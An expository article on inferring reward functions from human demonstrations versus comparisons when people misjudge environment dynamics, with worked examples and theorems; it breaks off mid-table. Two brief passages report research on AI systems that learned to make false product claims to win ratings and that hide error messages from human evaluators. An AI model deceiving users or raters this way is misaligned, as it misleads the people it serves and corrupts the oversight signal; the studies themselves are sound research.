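# Demonstrations or comparisons: learning a reward function from people with wrong beliefs about how the environment works

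## How a reward function is inferred from human choices

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what a person wants from what the person does, and then acts on the estimate. The estimate takes the form of a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to everything a machine might do. A programmer can also write a reward function by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The evidence for the estimate can be a demonstration, in which a person shows how the task should go, or a comparison, in which a person sees two recordings of behaviour and picks the better one.

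To infer a reward function from demonstrations or comparisons, a machine needs a model of how people choose. The usual model allows for random mistakes but assumes that the person knows what each action leads to, which is often false. Suppose a commuter walks home from a station. A path across a tiled courtyard takes three minutes and the street around it takes eight. The tiles are safe, but the commuter believes they are slippery and takes the street every evening. A household robot records these walks and knows the tiles are safe, so it has to explain the extra five minutes. If its model assumes the commuter also knows the tiles are safe, the best remaining explanation is that the commuter likes long walks. The robot could instead show the commuter recordings of both walks and ask which is preferable. Whether that gives a better answer depends on what people see and how they judge it.

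### States, actions and rewards

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$ (here, the commuter's position) and the person takes an action $a$ (a step in some direction). The dynamics, also called the transition function, give the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$. The person chooses actions based on their believed dynamics, which may differ from the true dynamics. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$.

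A trajectory $\xi$ is a sequence of states and actions, and a clip is a trajectory cut off before the task ends. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

$$G(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action is the return a person can expect after taking it and choosing well from then on:

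$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'),$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the best action in the next state.

If each minute of walking has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −50, with no discounting, the street is worth −8. The courtyard is worth −3 under the true dynamics, in which nobody falls. But the commuter believes the chance of a fall is 0.3 and so values the courtyard at −3 − 0.3 × 50 = −18. Taking the street is therefore sensible under the believed dynamics.

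### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a given reward function. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, trace the idea to work on optimal control in 1964. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed it as a problem for machine learning, and Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out the full set of reward functions that would make a given policy optimal.

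Preference-based learning uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. Two groups introduced it independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Christiano and colleagues then scaled it up to video games and simulated robots. Their contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. The machine learned most tasks from several hundred to several thousand comparisons each, and the contractors judged less than 1% of its experience. Developers of language models later adopted the same basic method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback.

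Kaufmann and colleagues give the usual case for comparisons over demonstrations. Good demonstrations are not always available, it is hard for a machine that learns from them to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A person who cannot fly a drone well can still tell a good flight from a bad one. These reasons do not directly concern false beliefs about the dynamics, though such beliefs are one obvious cause of poor demonstrations.

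### Boltzmann-rational choice

To learn from a choice, the machine needs the probability that a person with a given reward function would make it. Nearly all work in the area uses the same formula. If a person faces a set of options $C$, and option $c$ has value $v(c)$, then

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, v(c'))}.$$

This is called Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, choice. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one half the time at $\beta = 0$, with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%, at $\beta = 1$, and about 99.3% of the time at $\beta = 5$. The probability depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap in value, so a person with $\beta = 1$ who faces a gap of 5 also picks the better option about 99.3% of the time.

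For comparisons, Christiano and colleagues take the value of a clip to be the undiscounted sum of its rewards. This is return-based judgement, which the literature calls the partial return model, though people may instead judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. When the value is the sum of rewards, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

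For demonstrations, the options are usually the actions in each state and their values are $Q(s,a)$, so $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$. Most versions use a "soft" value, which replaces the value of the best next action with a smoothed maximum over all next actions, because the person's later choices will be noisy too.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives this formula from the idea that people settle for good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by $\varepsilon$ on average. Many probability distributions over the options fit that description. The one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds the least further information, is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. In the example with options worth 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.27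 corresponds to $\beta = 1$ and a shortfall of 0.007 to $\beta = 5$.

The derivation justifies the formula as a default for someone who knows nothing else about the chooser, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. Under the formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in value grows, whereas people seem to make some mistakes even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. This assumption raises the error rate in the 99.3% case from 0.7% to about 5.6%.

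### From choices to a reward estimate

Given a choice model, Bayes' rule turns an observed choice $c$ into a belief about the reward function:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\, P(r).$$

The prior $P(r)$ is the learner's belief before the observation, and the likelihood $P(c \mid r)$ comes from the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the robot in the courtyard example considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at the start: the commuter dislikes walking (−1 per minute) or enjoys it (+1 per minute). The robot's model uses the true dynamics and $\beta = 1$. If the commuter dislikes walking, the street is worse by 5 and the probability of choosing it is 0.7%. If the commuter enjoys walking, the probability is 99.3%. After seeing the commuter take the street on a single evening, the robot assigns a probability of 99.3% to the wrong hypothesis, that the commuter enjoys walking.

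Full Bayesian inference is rarely practical with large models, so most systems use maximum likelihood, which finds the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues do the equivalent by training neural networks to minimise the cross-entropy between predicted and actual answers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes the same method for demonstrations. The learner picks the reward parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of $-\log \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)$ over the recorded actions, where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the learner attributes to the person. The learner's model is misspecified if $\tilde\pi$ differs from how the person actually chooses, and wrong beliefs about dynamics are one source of this difference.

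There are two common ways to measure how bad the resulting estimate is. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the inferred and the true parameters, because nobody knows in advance where the machine will use the reward function. Ghosal and colleagues report regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function. A robot that escorts the commuter home by the street, wrongly believing that the commuter enjoys it, incurs a regret of 5 on every trip. The measures can disagree, since a large error in a parameter causes no regret in a place where every sensible route is the same.

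### Reward functions that choices cannot tell apart

Even with a perfect choice model, choices leave some ambiguity about the reward function. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration by an optimal demonstrator. Doubling all rewards doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. A noisy chooser reveals something about scale, because larger differences in reward produce fewer mistakes, but doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ gives the same choice probabilities. The learner can recover the scale only if it gets $\beta$ from another source.

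A less obvious case is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state. For instance, the reward could give the commuter a point for every metre closer to home and take away a point for every metre further away. Every complete walk from the station to the front door then earns the same bonus, so the ranking of routes does not change. Skalse and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that even noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories cannot detect potential shaping when $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state. Such comparisons also cannot detect positive rescaling, or changes to the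 reward for transitions that can never occur. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that shaping and positive rescaling together amount to multiplying the return by a positive constant and adding another constant.

This ambiguity leaves the learner with several candidate reward functions, including the true one. Misspecification is a separate problem, in which a wrong choice model can lead the learner to rule out the true reward function. Hong and colleagues set the ambiguity aside by assuming that a single best-fitting parameter exists, which they concede is a rather strong assumption.

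### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Demonstrations and comparisons look like very different kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues put them, and several others, into a single form that they call reward-rational choice. It has two ingredients. One is the set of options $C$ from which the person chose. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each option to the robot trajectory it stands for, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The probability of a choice is then

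$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[G(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[G(\xi)]\big)},$$

which is the Boltzmann formula with the expected return of the grounded trajectories as the value.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | Itself |
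| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the button, or doing nothing | Standing still from then on, or the robot's planned trajectory |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction that makes sense in the setting | All trajectories that fit the instruction, with equal probability |

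The framework lets a robot learn about the reward function from being switched off. Pressing the button has no reward of its own, but the person could have left the robot running, so the robot can treat the press as a comparison in which the person preferred stopping to carrying on.

The framework also lets us compare feedback types on equal terms. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person makes no mistakes, a comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and rules out one half. A demonstration is treated as better than every alternative, so it usually rules out more. But Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner never observes these alternatives and may be wrong about what they were.

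Beliefs about dynamics also enter at the same point. Ghosal and colleagues note that when outcomes are partly random, a demonstrator cannot choose a trajectory in advance, but can only choose actions and guess where each will lead. The learner predicts the consequences of those actions using its own model of the dynamics, while the commuter chose them using a different one. The same problem arises with other kinds of feedback, since a person who switches off a robot also has to predict what it was about to do.

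### Random error and dynamics bias

Treating the commuter's mistake as more noise, by lowering $\beta$, slows the robot's false conclusion but does not prevent it. With $\beta = 0.2$ instead of 1, the first evening moves the robot only to 73% confidence in the wrong hypothesis. But the commuter takes the street again every day, and after five evenings the robot's confidence is back at 99.3%. Setting $\beta = 0$ prevents the false conclusion only because the robot then learns nothing from anyone's choices.

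Random errors go in all directions, so they tend to cancel as evidence accumulates. A dynamics bias, which is a systematic gap between the believed and the true dynamics, pushes the same way each time. Under the Boltzmann formula with the true dynamics, someone who dislikes walking takes the street less than half the time at any positive $\beta$, so no positive $\beta$ describes such a person who takes it every evening. Ghosal and colleagues make the same point about the people they simulate, who choose Boltzmann-rationally according to distorted values but are not Boltzmann-rational for any positive $\beta$ when measured against the true values.

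If the robot's model instead included the commuter's belief about the tiles and the harm from a fall, it would predict that the commuter would almost certainly choose the street under both hypotheses, so the robot would stay close to its initial 50%. It would not learn that the commuter dislikes walking, but it would avoid concluding the opposite.

Psychologists have documented several kinds of dynamics bias, and Hong and colleagues pick out two. They describe the first as a tendency to underestimate the effects of inertia. Studies from around 1980 found that people make surprising errors when they draw the path of an object that has rolled off a cliff or dropped from a moving aeroplane. Someone with this bias who steers a drone may brake too late and overshoot the target, and a learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer that the target is farther along than it is. However,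 Smith, Battaglia and Vul argue in *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* that people draw on different systems of knowledge for different tasks, some more accurate than others. People who draw these paths badly would therefore not necessarily steer badly.

The second is the illusion of control. The psychologist Ellen Langer's definition, which *Behavior and illusions* quotes, is an expectation of personal success that is higher than the objective probability warrants. The review *Illusions of Control* reports that such illusions are common even in situations of pure chance, particularly where people are personally involved and focused on success. Hong and colleagues write the bias as a change to the dynamics,

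$$P_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)^n,$$

with $n$ above 1. If an action works 70% of the time and otherwise has one particular bad result, a person with $n = 2$ believes that it works 84% of the time, and a person with $n = 5$ believes 99%. Such a person will take risky routes that a well-informed person with the same goals would avoid, and a learner will tend to overestimate how much they want what lies at the end.

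There is some dispute about the direction of this second bias. Collins's *The illusion of the illusion of control* describes experiments by Gino and colleagues in which people overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. On that account, the earlier studies found only overestimation because they mostly tested people with no control, who could only overestimate it. If so, a learner that corrected every demonstrator for overconfidence would make some of its estimates worse.

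*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) also gives direct evidence that wrong beliefs shape the kind of behaviour machines learn from. A learned model of how players believed a game worked explained their actions better than the game's real dynamics did. The researchers then used the learned beliefs to translate what players were trying to do into controls that would achieve it in the real game, and the players' performance improved. The better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a model with more freedom tends to fit better.

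## Why wrong beliefs about dynamics should distort demonstrations and spare comparisons

The commuter takes the street because they predict that someone who crosses the tiles may fall. Every demonstrator has to make predictions like this, since they choose each action before they see what it does. A person who compares recordings of both walks doesn't have to predict the outcome, because they can see that the courtyard walk ended safely. This is the main reason to expect a false belief about the dynamics to distort demonstrations but not comparisons.

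In an appendix, Ghosal and colleagues say they expect biases about the dynamics to affect demonstrations, because demonstrating means planning a path through the environment. When someone compares two trajectories that have already taken place, the dynamics "play no role". They did not test this claim about comparisons. They simulated demonstrators with false beliefs about the dynamics, but the only bias they simulated for comparisons was myopia, in which the person gives too little weight to later rewards. They left other biases to future work. Their claim about comparisons therefore rests on the form of the choice models.

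### Where the dynamics enter

Ghosal and colleagues write the probability of a demonstration as a product over its steps:

$$P(\xi \mid r) = \prod_t \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta\, Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s_t,b)\big)}, \qquad Q^{\text{soft}}_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\text{soft}}_{t+1}(s').$$

The dynamics are the factor $P(s' \mid s,a)$ in the second formula. The person uses the believed dynamics there and the learner uses the true ones, so they assign different values to the same action even if they agree on every reward. For a single step the difference is

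$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, V^{\text{soft}}_{t+1}(s').$$

The full difference can be larger, because the values of later states also depend on the dynamics. A false belief about the last step of a task can therefore change what a person chooses at the first step.

For a comparison, the probability that the person prefers trajectory $\xi_A$ to $\xi_B$ is

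$$P(\xi_A \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, G(\xi_A))}{\exp(\beta\, G(\xi_A)) + \exp(\beta\, G(\xi_B))}.$$

The return $G$ adds up the rewards of the states and actions in the recording. Computing it doesn't require averaging over possible next states, because the recording shows which one occurred. So the person and the learner can disagree completely about the dynamics and still compute the same return. The learner needs the dynamics later to turn the inferred reward function into behaviour, but it then uses its own model, not the person's.

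*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* finds a similar contrast by asking what each kind of data leaves undetermined even when there is an unlimited amount of it. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations stay the same under potential shaping and under any change to the rewards that preserves each action's average reward under the dynamics. Suppose three crossings in ten end in a fall. A penalty of 10 for each fall then produces the same demonstrations as a penalty of 3 for every crossing, but the demonstrations would differ if the chance of a fall were different. If a person judges by return, their comparison of a recording of a fall with a recording of a safe crossing distinguishes the two reward functions.

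Noisy comparisons between clips of all lengths determine the reward for every transition except those that can never happen. So the learner needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. These theorems assume that the person chooses in the way the learner supposes, so they do not show how large an error a false belief causes.

### A short route and a long one

A small example shows the size of the effect. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, falling gives −10, and each step gives $-\theta$, where the true value of $\theta$ is 1. A short route takes two steps and ends with a ledge just before the goal. A long route takes six steps and avoids the ledge. The true chance of slipping on the ledge is 0, but the person believes it is 0.3. The learner knows the true dynamics and everything about the reward function except $\theta$. There is no discounting, and $\beta$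 is 1.

The person values the short route at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 2 and the long route at 10 − 6 = 4. Under the Boltzmann formula they take the long route with probability

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2} \approx 0.88.$$

The learner assumes that both routes are certain to reach the goal. It values the short route at $10 - 2\theta$ and the long route at $10 - 6\theta$, so the long route is worth $-4\theta$ more than the short one. Over many demonstrations, the person takes the long route 88% of the time, which the formula predicts only if the long route is worth 2 points more. The learner therefore infers that $\theta = -0.5$, meaning that the person likes extra steps and values each one at half a point.

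A robot that acts on this estimate takes the long route and loses 4 points of true reward on every trip. If it could also wander, it would delay reaching the goal as long as possible, because by its estimate every step earns reward and the goal keeps its full value.

If the believed chance of slipping is $p$, the learner's estimate is $1 - 5p$. At $p = 0.1$ the estimate is half the true penalty for a step. At $p = 0.2$ it is zero, as if the person did not care about distance, and above 0.2 it has the wrong sign. As with the commuter, lowering $\beta$ does not fix the error. A learner that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ needs a larger gap in value to explain the same behaviour, so it infers $\theta = -1$.

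Suppose the person instead compares recordings of the two finished routes. The short one has a return of 8 and the long one a return of 4, so the person picks the short one with probability $e^8/(e^8 + e^4)$, or about 0.98. The returns differ by $4\theta$, and a preference this strong requires a gap of 4, so the learner recovers $\theta = 1$. Even if the person still believes that the ledge is slippery, that belief doesn't affect the calculation.

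Some false beliefs don't distort demonstrations. If the person believed that both routes had a 0.3 chance of a fall at the end, they would value the short route at 2 and the long one at −2. The gap is 4, as it is under the true dynamics, so the learner would again find the right answer. A false belief distorts demonstrations when it changes how much better one option looks than another.

### Options the person does not consider

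A false belief can also make an option seem unavailable. Suppose the commuter thinks that the gate to the courtyard is locked. Taking the street then doesn't show which walk the commuter prefers, because only one seemed possible. A robot that knows the gate is open, and assumes the commuter knows it too, will infer that the commuter prefers the street.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, fuller packet. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

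The researchers measured the effect in four simulated grids that contained lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration available from one set of paths, and the robot interpreted it as the best from a different set. The sets can differ in five relevant ways, and for each way the researchers drew six random pairs of sets per grid. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

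| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's options and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the options did no harm. The high mean in the last row, 2.059, comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. It is only a rough estimate, since there were 24 trials and the standard deviation was 6.4. The bad cases arise because a demonstration can be the best of the person's options but the worst on the robot's list. In one case, the person had only two poor paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The alternatives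 on the robot's list were shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long paths through lava, the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have a large set of options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the reverse. In their example, someone using a joystick to make a robot arm carry a cup of coffee can't avoid spilling at least 75% of it. If the robot assumes that the person could have kept the cup level, it infers that they wanted to spill. The paper analyses a person who always picks the best option they have. At worst, a robot that overestimates this person's options becomes certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates them learns nothing.

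The two-route example easily produces both outcomes. If the person believes the short route is closed, they take the long one every time. A learner that lists both routes can always fit these choices better by making $\theta$ more negative, so its estimate falls without limit. A learner that lists only the long route gives the person's choice a probability of 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so its belief about $\theta$ does not change.

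For false beliefs about dynamics, Jonnavittula and Losey's advice looks like the better default. In the simulations, a large list lowered regret only where the person could choose the best option, and someone who wrongly thinks the best route is closed cannot choose it. A large list still helps avoid the situation in the last row of the table. The two papers may also disagree because Freedman and colleagues average over random sets of options, while Jonnavittula and Losey look at the worst case.

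A comparison avoids the problem because the person chooses between two recordings that the learner also has. A commuter who thinks the gate is locked can watch a recording of someone walking through it. The learner therefore cannot be wrong about the alternatives, as Jeon and colleagues warn it can be with demonstrations. Freedman and colleagues simulated only demonstrations, so their results show how much harm a wrong list of options can do, but not how much of that harm comparisons would prevent in practice.

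### Lucky outcomes

Recordings can seem misleading too, because a bad decision sometimes turns out well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that a person who judges by return can prefer a poor action with a lucky outcome, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. If robots learned to take poor actions from such preferences, comparisons would not be a good remedy for false beliefs.

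Wrong beliefs about dynamics do not distort comparisons, provided that the learner treats the answer as a choice between outcomes. Suppose that the ledge is slippery, with a 0.3 chance of a fall, and that the person wrongly believes it is safe. A recording of a lucky crossing has a return of 8, against 4 for the long route. The person prefers the crossing 98% of the time, and the learner infers $\theta = 1$, as before. The learner then plans with the true dynamics, under which the short route is worth 2 and the long route 4, so it takes the long route, which serves the person best. A learner that treated the preference as advice to cross the ledge would choose the short route instead.

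Luck does cause a different difficulty. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much better a win is than the safe outcome, and the learner can't work that out from the order of the outcomes. Knox and colleagues prove this with an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky action is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is above 10. But a person who judges by return and makes no mistakes will rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, however small the prize, so their answers are the same for a prize of 9 as for a prize of 11.

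Random mistakes solve this in principle, since their frequency depends on the size of the gap, but in practice the differences in frequency can be tiny. At $\beta = 1$ the person would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to the win about 12 times in 100,000 with a prize of 9, and about twice in 100,000 with a prize of 11. Detecting that difference would take more questions than anyone will ask. At $\beta = 0.1$ the error rates are 29% and 25%, which a learner could tell apart with a few thousand answers.

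The learner could instead ask the person to choose between gambles, or probability distributions over trajectories. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that with enough such choices the learner can rank policies correctly. The question would have to state the odds, since otherwise the person would infer them from their believed dynamics. Even without gambles, luck leaves the learner short of information but doesn't push its estimate towards the person's false beliefs, which the demonstrations in the two-route example did.

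### What the argument takes for granted

The argument for comparisons requires that the recordings show the outcomes, that the person sees everything in them that affects the reward, that the trajectories run to the end of the task, and that the person judges them by return. If any of these conditions fails, the person's beliefs about the dynamics can affect the answer.

The first is easy to violate, because showing people plans often takes less work than showing them results. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), for example, had people compare planned paths that nobody carried out. Someone who sees only a plan of the two routes has to predict whether the walker will slip. They value the short route at 2 and the long one at 4, just as a demonstrator would, and a learner that scores the plans under the true dynamics again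 infers $\theta = -0.5$.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers and found some evidence that it matters whether judges see outcomes. When judges rated the advice before knowing the outcome, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbots had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had a resolution it lacked. When judges saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice, the value of the purchases rose instead. The judges in training were language models standing in for people, but a user study with real participants also favoured the method. This support is indirect because the false beliefs were mostly about products, not about dynamics in the strict sense.

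The outcomes in that study were simulated, but the argument still holds. A person who judges by return can compare two simulated trajectories as well as two real ones, as long as the learner scores the same trajectories that the person saw. The argument does require that the outcomes not come from the person's own forecast.

Visibility matters for a similar reason. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from an earlier result that when people see everything, their Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories determine every return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. They then model people who see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose by expected return under that belief. From these choices, a standard learner infers how good a trajectory looks to the person, which may differ from how good it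 is. In one of their examples, a software assistant hides an error message during an installation. A person who takes the lack of an error message as a good sign will prefer that run to an equally unsuccessful one that displays the error.

Lang and colleagues mainly study deception, but a person's guess about the hidden part can also depend on the person's beliefs about the dynamics. If the camera lost sight of the walker at the ledge and never showed whether they reached the goal, the person would again be comparing 2 with 4.

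Clips that end early leave out part of the outcome too. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as judging a clip by its rewards plus an estimate of what would follow, which can depend on their beliefs about the dynamics. Clips of equal length have another drawback, even when people do not look ahead. Knox and colleagues show that adding a constant to every step's reward changes both returns by the same amount, so it does not affect the answers. But it can reverse the task, since the best policy is to stay away from a goal if each step towards it earns +1 instead of −1. The comparison in the two-route example reveals $\theta$ only because one route has four more steps than the other.

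The last condition concerns how the person judges the recordings. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes return-based judgement as a preference about outcomes, whereas advantage-based judgement can also reflect a preference about decisions. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do both, and that training or the wording of the question can affect which they use. The two models predict the same answers if the environment is deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The two-route example fits this case under the true dynamics, but the person believes that crossing the ledge is risky. They could watch the walker cross safely, conclude that it was a reckless decision that happened to work out, and still prefer the long route.

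## Theorems on demonstrations given under wrong beliefs about dynamics

In the two-route example, the learner's estimate was off by $5p$ when the person believed that the ledge was slippery with probability $p$. The error was small when $p$ was small, but a large enough $p$ reversed the sign of the estimate. If small false beliefs always caused only small errors, a roughly correct model of the person would be enough to infer a roughly correct reward function from demonstrations.

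Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that the standard models of demonstrators offer no useful guarantee once the believed dynamics differ from the learner's by any amount. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the squared reward error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Despite appearing to conflict, the two results are compatible, mainly because they allow different sets of reward functions.

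### When a model of the demonstrator is robust

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) treats a model of a demonstrator as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The learner assumes $f$, but the person behaves according to another function $g$. With unlimited data, the learner sees the person's whole policy $g(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward function, and infers a reward function $r_h$ such that $f(r_h) = g(r^*)$. The model is robust if $r_h$ is always close enough to $r^*$.

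In that paper, "close enough" meant that the two reward functions had the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranked all policies in the same order. No standard model passed either test when the dynamics were wrong. But the tests were all-or-nothing, and the paper suggested that nearly correct dynamics would presumably give nearly correct optimal policies.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, returned to the question with a distance $d$ between reward functions. They call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

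1. If $f(r_1) = g(r_2)$, then $d(r_1, r_2) \le \epsilon$.
2. If $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$, then $d(r_1, r_2) \le \epsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce is also one that $f$ can produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

The first condition limits the learner's error when its model is wrong, and the second limits it when the model is right. The third ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model. The fourth just requires the model to be misspecified.

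The distance, known as STARC, compares how two reward functions rank policies. Rewards here can also depend on the next state, written $r(s,a,s')$. The calculation first removes differences due to potential shaping and redistribution, which never affect the ranking. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the action's average reward the same, as in the earlier example of penalties for falling and for crossing. The calculation then rescales both reward functions to length one and takes half the ordinary distance between them.

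A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that is zero everywhere is 0.5 from any reward function that ranks some policies above others. A learner that always returned this zero reward function, whatever its data, would therefore never be off by more than 0.5.

### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

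The main theorem applies to any model whose predictions stay the same under redistribution, including the optimal model, the Boltzmann-rational model and the maximum causal entropy model (the Boltzmann model with soft values). If the person's dynamics differ from the learner's, no such model is $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, even if the difference is arbitrarily small and concerns a single action in a single state. The worst-case guarantee is therefore no better than that of a learner that ignores its data. Skalse and Abate prove the same for a slightly wrong discount factor.

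Suppose Anna and Ben can each cross the ledge or stay put for a reward of 0, and both believe that crossing ends in a fall with probability 0.3. Anna gains 3 from a safe crossing and loses 7 from a fall. Ben loses 3 from a safe crossing and gains 7 from a fall. Anna expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0 from crossing, and Ben also expects 0, so under the Boltzmann model both cross half the time. In fact nobody falls, so crossing is worth 3 to Anna and −3 to Ben. A learner that knows the true dynamics infers from their behavior that a safe crossing is worth 0 to both.

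The proof builds such a pair for any false belief. It picks an action for which the two dynamics differ and finds a reward function $r^\dagger$ that is zero everywhere else and satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} P_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s,a)\, r^\dagger(s,a,s') = 0, \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r^\dagger(s,a,s') = 1.$$

These equations always have a solution if the two distributions differ. Someone with reward function $r^\dagger$ then behaves like someone with $-r^\dagger$, because both expect zero reward from the action. Under the true dynamics, the distance between the two reward functions is 1. The learner must give the same answer for both people, so its answer is at least 0.5 away from one of the two reward functions.

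Even a learner that knew exactly what Anna and Ben believed could not tell them apart, because they do the same things. Skalse and Abate make the general point in their earlier paper that none of the standard models can guarantee that a reward function learned under one set of dynamics gives the right optimal policies under another, "with or without misspecification". Comparisons would easily tell Anna and Ben apart if they judge by return. Given a recording of a safe crossing and one of staying put, Anna prefers the crossing 95% of the time at $\beta = 1$, and Ben prefers it 5% of the time.

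In the example of Anna and Ben, the learner reaches no conclusion, but a learner can also end up confident and wrong. Skalse and Abate describe a grid that wraps around at the edges. The person believes the floor is slippery, so pressing "right" moves them right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. In fact, every move goes exactly where the person intends. The following two reward functions fit Skalse and Abate's description.

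| Move | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

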